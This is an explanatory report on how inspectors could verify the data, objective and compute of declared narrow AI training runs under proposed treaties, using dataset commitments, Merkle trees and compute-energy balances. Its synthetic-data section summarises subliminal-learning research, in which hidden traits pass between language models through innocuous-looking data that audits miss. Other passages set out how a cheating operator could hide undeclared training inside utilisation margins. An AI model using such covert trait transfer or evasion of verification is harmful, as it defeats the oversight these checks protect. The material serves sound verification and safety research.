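# Verifying the training data and purpose of declared narrow AI training runs

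## What a declared narrow run is and what has to be checked

Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would halt or cap the training of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such agreements could still allow narrow models, which are built for one domain and not for general language or reasoning tasks. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins or next week's weather, for example, is trained by much the same methods and on the same chips as a chatbot, but it cannot write software or plan. Narrow models are useful in medicine and science and do not seem to pose the dangers that motivate the agreements, so drafters have a reason to exempt them.

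An exemption of this kind requires a declared run, meaning that the operator reports the data, objective, model and computing power to an inspecting body before training starts. The operator, called the Prover, must show that the declaration is true. The inspecting body, called the Verifier, checks it without trusting the Prover. In the hardest case, the two are rival states.

The Verifier cannot learn much by looking at the data centre from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI chips, observes that beneficial and harmful training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Existing law does not offer a method to copy either. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above a certain amount of training computation. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*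 (2026), regulators there and elsewhere rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none of the jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical means of checking them.

### The exemption in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full example of such an agreement, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for one does not exist, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was still urging the two countries' presidents to negotiate a pause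 (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation used in training, which they count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| Size of the run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- |
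| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, except under a carve-out |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. The cap of 10^24 is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the state of the art in mid-2025.

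These limits are unusually low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. The other three proposals with thresholds set their prohibitions at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Two of them also have a licensing or monitoring tier, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. The number of narrow runs that need checking therefore depends heavily on which proposal a treaty follows.

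Article IV of the MIRI draft governs the monitored band. Before a run begins, the state in charge of it must report all training code, all training data and the estimated total FLOP, and must give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

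Under the exemption in the fourth paragraph of the same article, the technical body may authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes this as a power to authorise specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". A carve-out can give a run in the monitored band a presumption of approval, or let a run exceed 10^24 FLOP under oversight. The second power matters more because it is the draft's only route to new training above the cap.

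That paragraph does not name protein or weather models. Article VIII permits and encourages application-specific work such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but it regulates research and does not lift any limit on the size of a run. A protein model below 10^24 FLOP would still need the ordinary report and approvals, but no carve-out. Whether a larger one received a carve-out would depend on the Director-General's view of what is safe, since the draft contains no test of narrowness. A different version of Article IV, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires a two-thirds vote of the agreement's Executive Council for each carve-out. That version is looser about ordinary runs, which count as approved if the inspectorate does not reply within 30 days.

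Neither version explains how an inspector would confirm that the reported data were the data used to train the model. Article VII of the longer draft lists some tools, including declarations of what the chips are doing and reruns of declared work. Article IV leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that has not been written yet.

### Weights, tokens, loss and checkpoints

The running example is a hypothetical protein model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. A single H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), would need some 42,000 hours for this, and a cluster of 256 would need about a week. Under the MIRI draft, the run falls in the monitored band, at six times the reporting threshold and 6% of the cap.

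The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A token is the smallest piece of data that the model takes in. For a language model, it is a word or part of a word. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, and protein models usually treat each amino acid as one token.

In a typical set-up, the training program hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model computes a probability for each of the twenty possible amino acids at every hidden position. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct amino acid, averaged over many hidden positions. A model that gives all twenty amino acids equal probability has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. If it gives the correct one a probability of one half,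 the loss drops to about 0.7.

The program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way:

w_new = w_old − η × ∇L

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update with each batch of sequences until the data run out. The rule that defines the loss is the training objective, which in this example is to fill gaps in protein sequences.

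Very little in this procedure is specific to proteins. The same code would produce a language model if given English text and a different list of tokens. The finished model is a file of 10 billion numbers, with no readable record of the training that produced them.

A Verifier therefore needs evidence from the run itself. Operators of large runs already save checkpoints at intervals. In the example, each would be about 20 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on this practice and proposes that the Prover hand over a training transcript, which consists of the data, the order in which the program used them, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The Verifier then has to check whether the transcript is true.

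### Five claims in one declaration

The statement "We trained a protein model on this dataset" contains at least five separate claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

1. Data use: the run trained on the declared sequences, and on all of them. If this is false, the Prover skipped some of the declared work and had computing time left over.
2. Exclusivity: nothing except the declared data went into the model. If this is false, the model may have learned language, programming or anything else that the Prover left out of the report.
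3. Objective: the program minimised the declared loss. If this is false, the Prover used the right data to teach the model a different task.
4. Provenance: this run, from the declared starting weights, produced the model that the Prover presents. If this is false, the model may come from another run altogether, or it may have begun as a general model.
5. Compute: the chips assigned to the run served no other run. If this is false, the protein model may be perfectly genuine and also a cover for a second model.

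The compute claim is easy to overlook because inspecting the protein model cannot settle it. Suppose the Prover books 256 H100s for ten days, or about 61,000 GPU-hours, and the protein run accounts for 42,000. At the same efficiency, the remaining 19,000 would support another run of nearly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, itself large enough to require a report under the MIRI draft. Under the draft's definition, training runs also include fine-tuning and any large search over settings that updates a model's weights, so an honest declaration has to cover the trial runs before the main one.

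The claims also support each other. Choi and colleagues point out that a Prover who omits some declared data can use the omission to hide an addition, because the amount of training then looks right. A Verifier who neglects data use therefore weakens the case for exclusivity, even if the omission itself seems harmless. Exclusivity also depends on provenance, because a model that starts from a chatbot's weights is still shaped by the chatbot's training data, even if all its later training was on proteins.

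All five concern whether the declaration is true. Whether a truthfully declared run deserves an exemption is a separate judgement about its purpose. Some weapons treaties also require this kind of judgement.

### Why exclusivity is the hardest to show

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, describes an asymmetry that affects all arms control. A state can usually prove that something exists by producing it, but proving that something does not exist takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds and still leaves some doubt. For example, a state can give a credible account of what one research team has been doing, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing something else.

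Two of the five claims, exclusivity and compute, are negative in this way. Compute is physical, so inspectors can count the chips in a building, though that count misses chips hidden elsewhere. Harack and colleagues note that when the total quantity of an input is known and finite, every use the Prover accounts for leaves less for undeclared uses. Inspectors have no such total for data, because a copy of a text collection costs almost nothing and fits on a few disks, and training on it doesn't use it up.

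To check data use, the Verifier can pick a declared protein at random and look for signs that the model trained on it. It cannot check exclusivity the same way, because it has no list of undeclared items to pick from. Choi and colleagues ran into this problem. They developed a test that needs little computation and relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. The test failed to reveal undeclared additions, because the Verifier does not know which items to try. Repeating part of the training did expose additions in their experiments, but only in the parts they repeated. They concede that their methods would miss a modest quantity of extra data confined to a few stretches of the run.

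The MIRI thresholds suggest a rough yardstick for how much undeclared data should worry a Verifier. Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it, so a Prover who hides less than that inside a declared run gains little that it could not have gained openly from a separate run. That threshold is a sixth of the run in the protein example, 1% of a run at the cap, and 0.1% of a carve-out run of 10^25 FLOP, so the largest exempted runs need the most sensitive checks. The yardstick only suits a Verifier concerned with general capability. Far smaller additions matter if the worry is a small but dangerous dataset, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to catch those.

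A run as small as the protein example is of limited concern today, but the concern grows with time. Even if the whole run secretly went to text, 6 × 10^22 FLOP is about a fifth of the 3.14 × 10^23 that Shavit gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and the result would be unimpressive by current standards. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that pace, 6 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The draft agreement bans the research that drives this trend, so the case for checking small runs depends on how well that ban would hold, though the case for checking carve-out runs above the cap does not.

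### A Prover who does not want to be caught

The Verifier could in principle repeat the entire run and compare the results. Choi and colleagues reject this as a routine method because a government that repeated every developer's runs would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Any method that uses less computing power leaves part of the run unchecked. Whether that is acceptable depends on what sort of opponent the Verifier expects.

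Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, who follows the rules of a protocol, or a malicious one, who may do anything. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* added an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who may cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. Shavit adopts this assumption for AI training, as do Choi and colleagues. Their Prover might gain from breaking the rules, but will do so only if it expects to still appear compliant.

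Against such a Prover, a check that sometimes fails can still be good enough. Let p be the probability that the Verifier catches a false declaration, a quantity that cryptographers call the deterrence factor when the protocol guarantees it. If the Prover gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses L when caught, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, that is, when p < G / (G + L).

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating successfully, a 10% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat. If the loss and gain are equal, the Verifier needs a 50% chance of detection.

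Random selection is a cheap way to raise p. Suppose a fraction q of the run's segments is false, and the Verifier examines k segments that the Prover could not predict. If examining a false segment always exposes it, then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a sixth of the segments are false, the Verifier needs 17 checks for a 95% chance of detection. It needs 59 checks if 5% are false and 299 if 1% are false. The number depends on the fraction of false segments and not on the length of the run, so a week-long run and a six-month run with the same fraction need the same number of checks. Undeclared data are much harder to find when they are concentrated in a few places, because fewer segments are false.

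Declarations make this sampling far more productive, because a Prover who declares a run also tells the Verifier where to look. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine to detect an undeclared, forbidden run, assuming that each chip occasionally logs a trace of the weights in its memory. For an owner of 1,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 within 30 days takes 243 chip inspections a year. A run of about 10^25 FLOP takes only 7, because it occupies many more of the chips. By the same formula, a run the size of the protein example would take well over 1,000 inspections a year, more than one for every chip, so searching the hardware is a poor way to find small runs.

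The covert model does not cover a state that has decided to break out of the treaty and no longer cares about being detected. Scher and colleagues leave that case to sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The model also takes L as given. If a government believed that a secret AI programme would bring a decisive advantage, G could be enormous, and only a very high p or a very severe penalty would deter it.

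A treaty Verifier would want evidence of cheating that it can show to others. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the original scheme the party who detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else, and discusses later protocols that produce evidence any third party can check. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus, so a member caught with a false declaration could block a joint response. The other member would have to respond alone or persuade the remaining parties, and for that it would need evidence they could examine themselves.

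## Committing to the dataset before training

Evidence that third parties can examine must start from a fixed record of what the Prover declared. The MIRI draft requires a state to report its training data in advance, but a Prover could later hand over a different version of the data and claim that nothing had changed. A commitment, which is a short value published before training, prevents this by fixing the dataset without revealing it.

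The Prover commits to its dataset before training because it could otherwise look afterwards for data that suit the finished model. Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers forged the training records of small neural networks to support false claims about the training data. They therefore require that a Prover be unable, however long it searches, to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

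### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one amino acid in a terabyte of sequences gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash alone or to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts.

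Many scientific repositories use an older hash function, MD5, so that users can check for damaged downloads. SEEK's *Checksum fingerprints*, a help page from a platform for sharing research data, recommends MD5 for most cases and says that two different files rarely have the same hash and are hard to construct deliberately. MD5 is good enough for detecting accidental damage but not for verifying a treaty. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a Prover could commit to one file and later show the other.

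If the Prover hashed the whole dataset as a single file, it would have to reveal everything before anyone could check a part. A Merkle tree avoids this. The Prover hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the Merkle root. With four protein sequences r1 to r4, a hash function H, and the sign ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the tree is:

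```
h1 = H(r1)   h2 = H(r2)   h3 = H(r3)   h4 = H(r4)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)          h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

Suppose the Prover has published the root and the Verifier asks to see the third record. The Prover sends r3 together with h4 and h12. The Verifier hashes r3 to get h3, joins it with h4 and hashes again to get h34, then joins h12 with h34 and hashes once more. If the result equals the published root, r3 was the third record when the Prover made the commitment. The Verifier can check this without seeing the other three records.

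With four records this saves little, but the proof grows by only one hash each time the dataset doubles. The protein example has 1 trillion tokens, which at about 350 amino acids per protein would be nearly 3 billion sequences if none repeated. The proof for any one of them would be 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

### Making the commitment

For the protein run, the procedure would have five steps.

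1. The Prover fixes a record format: for instance, one protein per record, amino-acid letters only, no names or comments, at most 1,024 letters, in alphabetical order. Two people with the same data must arrive at exactly the same bytes, since even a stray space changes the hash.
2. It hashes each record. If the data are private, it first attaches a random string to each one. Otherwise a Verifier who receives the hash of a neighbouring record, such as h4 above, could test guesses against it.
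3. It builds the tree and declares the number of records and tokens, because a root gives no indication of how much data lies beneath it.
4. It publishes the root with a timestamp from somebody else, such as a public ledger, or a receipt that both governments keep.
5. Later, the Verifier picks positions at random and the Prover opens those records. A Prover who cannot open a position has failed the check.

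A timestamp shows that the dataset existed by a certain date, but not that training began after that date. The Verifier therefore needs another way to tie the run to the commitment, such as having an inspector present when training starts or deriving the run's random seeds from the dataset's hash.

The commitment can cover more than data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that a developer publish one hash computed from a description of the model's architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights. Including the starting weights helps with the provenance claim, because the Prover cannot later substitute different ones. Computing and publishing this hash needs only ordinary software. They expect the rest of their scheme, which includes further commitments during training,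 to take about three years to reach a proof of concept.

### Checking the root against public data

When the declared data are public, the Verifier can download the same release, apply the same record format and recompute the root. If the roots match, the Verifier knows every record in the declared dataset without the Prover disclosing them. This works only if both sides can obtain exactly the same release, and scientific databases change often.

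UniRef comes from UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences. It groups similar sequences at 100%, 90% or 50% identity, and UniProt updates it every eight weeks, according to the documentation of Unity, a university computing cluster that keeps a copy. UniProt (2026) numbers its releases, such as 2026_04, and publishes the size and MD5 hash of each file listed in its release files. The release number is essential because UniProt warns that file names may stay the same from one release to the next while the data differ. The weakness of MD5 is less serious here because nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as one that someone else has already published, and the Verifier can also compute a SHA-256 hash from its own download.

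The declaration must also state how many times the program went through the data. In January 2026, a mirror at the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ) listed the sequences in the larger, unreviewed part of UniProt at 49 GB compressed. At roughly half a byte per amino acid, that is at most about 100 billion tokens. A Prover who declares this dataset and a 1-trillion-token run is therefore declaring about ten passes through the data.

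The Protein Data Bank (PDB), which holds experimentally determined molecular structures, changes every Wednesday. *PDB Archive Downloads*, from wwPDB, the international organisation that runs the archive, lists modification dates for the entries but no checksums. wwPDB also offers annual snapshots as a stable set for analysis. The snapshot of 1 January 2026 contains 246,905 structures and takes up 1,583 GB, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026). Servers in the United States and Japan provide copies, so a distrustful Verifier could compare two.

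A Prover who used the weekly archive instead of a snapshot would be harder to check. wwPDB's *PDB Versioned Archive* distinguishes major changes (to the atomic coordinates, sequence or chemical description) from minor ones, such as an updated citation. wwPDB commits to keeping every major version of an entry, but not every minor one. Even a corrected citation changes the file's hash, though it has no bearing on the protein's shape.

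Users of ERA5, the European reconstruction of hourly global weather since 1940, normally request particular variables, dates and regions, and a server assembles a file for them. Two people can therefore have the same numbers in files with different hashes, so a commitment to ERA5 would have to cover the numbers themselves, in a fixed order and precision. The most recent months are also preliminary and may change. OpenGenome2, the collection of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute compiled for its Evo 2 model, is easier to commit to because the institute distributes it through Hugging Face, a hosting service that gives each revision of a dataset its own identifier and displays SHA-256 hashes for large files.

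In all four cases the Verifier would do well to save its own copy on the day of the declaration.

### Filtering, deduplication and tokenisation

Developers rarely train on an unmodified public release. They filter out fragments and faulty entries, remove near-duplicates so that well-studied proteins do not dominate, shorten long sequences, and convert letters into token numbers. Each step changes the bytes, so the root of the records used in training bears no visible relation to the root of the public release, even if the Prover is honest.

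The Prover can show that the processed records came from the raw release by committing to both, along with the preprocessing code. The Verifier then runs the code on its own copy of the release and checks that the output matches the commitment to the processed records. This takes far less compute than repeating the training, but it works only if the code gives identical output every time. The Prover therefore has to fix the software versions, the input order and the random seeds.

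Deduplication is the most awkward step. The usual tools sort sequences into clusters and keep one representative of each, and the choice of representative can depend on the order of the input and the version of the tool. The input also changes over time. RCSB PDB's *FTP Services* describes clustering all protein chains in the archive every week at several levels of similarity, so an instruction like "remove chains more than 30% identical" gives a different result from one week to the next. Uniclust, a set of clustered protein databases, uses a better convention by including both the identity threshold and the UniProt release in each file name.

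If the Verifier cannot reproduce the clustering exactly, it can at least confirm that every processed record appears in the public release. This weaker check excludes records from outside the release, which matters most for exclusivity, but the Prover can still choose which public records to keep.

### Private records

Some legitimate runs will include data that nobody else has, such as a drug company's own measurements or patient records. The Verifier can only open a sample of this data. As with segments of a run, opening 299 random records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 1% of them are false.

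Sampling by record can be badly misleading when records differ in length. Suppose a dataset contains 1 million genuine proteins of 350 tokens each and 100 foreign records of 10 million tokens each. The foreign records make up 0.01% of the records but 74% of the tokens, and opening 299 records at random would have only a 3% chance of finding one. Setting a maximum record length prevents this, as does choosing tokens at random and opening the records that contain them.

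Opening records to inspection exposes confidential data. Opening 299 records out of 100 million discloses very little, but a Verifier looking for a small, dangerous addition needs to open many more. Detecting a share of 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 openings, and each one reveals a real record to a possible rival. Choi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the Verifier may see all the data and will keep it safe, which suits a domestic regulator better than a foreign government. The Verifier must also be able to recognise a genuine record. This is difficult for many proteins from soil or seawater, which have no known relatives, so an unfamiliar string of amino-acid letters is weak evidence of whether a record is genuine.

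A custodian could reduce the disclosure. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to commercial developers and verify that they had used nothing else. The proposal is meant for general models and for sharing the profits of AI, but a similar body could hold private scientific records and inspect them without passing them on. The proposed trust would be national, and a rival state would have no reason to rely on it, so for a treaty the two sides would have to run such a body jointly.

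### Text inside scientific datasets

A developer who declares "We trained on UniProt" could have used only the protein sequences or also their written annotations, and these are very different runs. In DDBJ's listing, Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators have reviewed, takes up 89 MB as compressed sequences and 660 MB with annotations. The unreviewed part takes up 49 GB and 150 GB. The annotations include descriptions of what proteins do, and UniProt also distributes literature citations, diseases and keywords in separate files. This material is English text, though much of it is repetitive and far narrower than the web text used to train a chatbot.

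Even sequence files contain some text. In Uniclust's files, the header line above a sequence can include up to five functional annotations from members of its cluster. A Verifier should therefore ask for a commitment to the processed records rather than to the names of the source files. If the format allows only amino-acid letters, a short program can check every public record, and the sampled private ones, for other characters.

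Such a rule would exclude some useful science, since some protein models also take written descriptions as input. A treaty could let researchers declare the text as a separate dataset with its own root and size, so that the Verifier can judge it as text.

### Synthetic data from a general model

A format check cannot establish who or what produced a record. Banning all model output would not work, because reputable scientific datasets contain a lot of it. ERA5 combines observations with a weather model, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on protein structures that its own network had predicted. The weather model and DeepMind's network are both narrow. A general model is more worrying, because it could write data that look scientific and pass on some of its own traits through them.

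Experiments on language models have found an effect of this kind, called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers (Nief, Fu and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. In the original experiments it removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A second model, the student, starts from the same base model and trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

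In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from Alibaba, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

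Later work weakened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models that differed in initial weights, data, size or architecture. They found some transfer in every case, though its strength varied. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the typical gain among these students was 35 percentage points. When they came from two families with different architectures, only 14% of students did so, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. A few unrelated pairs showed much larger gains, but the strongest cross-model results often followed prolonged training that also damaged the student's command of language.

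Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and concluded that it was an artefact of using adapters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast at first. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with far more distinct examples, training all the weights transmitted the preference too. Since a declared run would train all the weights on a very large dataset, the early negative results are weak evidence that the effect would not occur there.

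Whether skills can pass this way matters more to a Verifier than whether a fondness for cats can. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, which the base model could not do. They then trained a student on the teacher's lists of words and answers to unrelated instructions, along with the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. The student accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the text alone accounted for none of it. A record format that admits only plain sequences would exclude these probabilities, but text alone can still improve a skill the student already has in part. The same team used it to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

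Inspectors probably could not detect any of this by reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary auditing of the training data would miss the signal, though they report early signs that the weight changes the data produce could reveal it. The general model does not have to write the data, either. Feng and colleagues describe a method that transmits a preference by selecting examples from an existing dataset according to a biased model's scores. It worked on pairs of written answers, and nobody in these studies tried it on proteins. Still, it is a reason not to let the Prover alone choose the public records, and to require preprocessing code that the Verifier can rerun.

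None of these experiments used scientific data or a narrow model as the student. A protein model that starts from random weights and reads only amino acids shares very little with a chatbot, so current evidence suggests that anything it picked up this way would be weak. It would also have almost no way to express a preference about animals. The risk is much greater if the declared run starts from a general model's weights. The practical response is to require the Prover to commit to the starting weights along with the data, and to name the model that generated any synthetic records.

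Even with a perfect match, the commitment fixes only what the Prover declared. It does not show that the training run used those data, or used only those data. The Prover could publish the root of a genuine UniRef release, open every private record on request, and then train on half of the declared proteins or add English text. The root would be the same because it depends only on the declared data.

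## Comparing declared size with measured compute and energy

Training on half of the declared proteins takes about half of the declared computation, and adding English text to the full set takes more computation than the Prover declared. The Verifier can therefore calculate how much arithmetic the declared run requires and compare it with how much the chips performed. United Nations inspectors drew up a similar material balance in Iraq when they compared imports of bacterial growth medium with its declared uses.

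### The 6ND estimate

A simple formula gives the approximate size of most training runs:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token.

In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the program multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts this as two FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes four more. One multiplication and one addition find the slope of the loss for that parameter, and another of each pass the error back to the previous layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the resulting total of six, and *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) puts the backward pass at about twice the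 FLOP of the forward pass for any model. For the protein example, 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its sequence. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses a fuller version:

C = 6D × [L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

L is the number of layers, d their width, h the width of an inner layer, S the sequence length and V the number of distinct tokens. The attention term is 2Sd. In a protein model with 50 layers of width 4,096, which has about 10 billion parameters, it adds about 4% to the compute for sequences of 1,024 amino acids. It matters much more in small models. The smallest model in EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, a family of protein models, has a width of 960 and takes sequences of up to 2,048 amino acids. At that length, attention adds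 more than a third. A Verifier who estimated that model's compute as 6ND would mistake legitimate attention computation for undeclared work.

### Where the formula fails

D counts a token again each time the model processes it, so the size of the dataset is not enough to calculate it. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) computes D as the number of tokens per training step times the number of steps. For example, one of the small models in *Protein language models meet reduced amino acid alphabets* was trained for 240,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. That is about 246 million sequences, or 3.3 passes through the UniRef90 database.

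A sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should count only the parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate its training computation about eighteenfold.

Other scientific models do not fit the formula at all. AlphaFold 2 compares amino acids in pairs and triples, so the computation it needs rises much faster than the length of the protein, and it passes each protein through the network several times. Some weather models apply one set of weights to every point on a global grid, so a model with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. In these cases the Verifier can count the operations directly. *ScAn-Bench* does this for models that combine images and text, using a profiler (a tool that records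 what a program does) to measure one forward pass on one sample. A Verifier could profile the declared code the same way, triple the result to include the backward pass, and multiply by the declared number of samples.

The chips may also do more arithmetic than the training method requires. Many programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) leaves this recomputation out of its FLOP count. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the actual work from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes in rules based on thresholds. A treaty would therefore have to state which operations count.

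### Chip-hours and energy for the protein run

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 989 TFLOP/s. No training run reaches this speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 40%, the protein run needs

6 × 10^22 / (0.40 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 42,000 GPU-hours.

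At 700 watts per chip, this takes about 29 megawatt-hours (MWh), roughly the electricity three American households use in a year. Cooling and the other server hardware also use energy. If they added 70%, the building's meter would show about 50 MWh.

The Verifier can now compare three figures: the FLOP implied by the declaration, the chip-hours in the operator's records and the metered energy. These should agree to within some margin of error, but a Prover could hide undeclared compute within that margin.

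A discrepancy of 5% is 3 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to pass 50 billion undeclared tokens through the same model. An error in the declared utilisation can easily produce a larger discrepancy. If the Prover declares 40% but its software achieves 50%, the same 42,000 GPU-hours yield 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter more than declared. The hidden 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP alone would exceed the reporting threshold of 10^22 in the MIRI draft. A true utilisation of 47% would be enough to hide a run at the threshold.

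A language model trained on this much computation would be weak by current standards. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) assumes 28 billion training tokens for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training its 1.5 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the 5% discrepancy is enough for twelve such runs. The utilisation gap is about the amount of computation used to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. GPT-J wrote fluent English and short pieces of code but was unreliable on facts and arithmetic. Today's better training methods would produce a stronger model with the same computation. A Prover who already had a chatbot with 100 billion parameters could instead use the computation in the utilisation gap to train it on another 25 billion tokens, which may be more valuable than a weak new model.

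The Verifier can narrow the gap by running the declared code on the Prover's chips for an hour and counting the tokens per second, which replaces the declared utilisation with a measured one. The Verifier also has to check that the code is not needlessly slow, since a Prover could declare an inefficient program and then train with a faster one. Throughput will still vary somewhat even if everyone is honest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites reports that temperature shifts throughput by 1–2% over a day. Overheated chips and congested links can cut it by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A margin of a few percent therefore seems realistic for a well-documented run, though I know of no trial against an uncooperative operator.

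### ESM3 as a test case

ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, shows what the balance can do with published figures. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reports 98 billion parameters, 771 billion unique tokens from 2.78 billion proteins, and 10^24 FLOP. The developers' scientific paper gives the total more exactly as 1.07 × 10^24. A single pass through the data would take

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

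which is less than half of the reported total. To reach that total, the model would have had to process about 1.8 trillion tokens, or go through the data 2.4 times on average.

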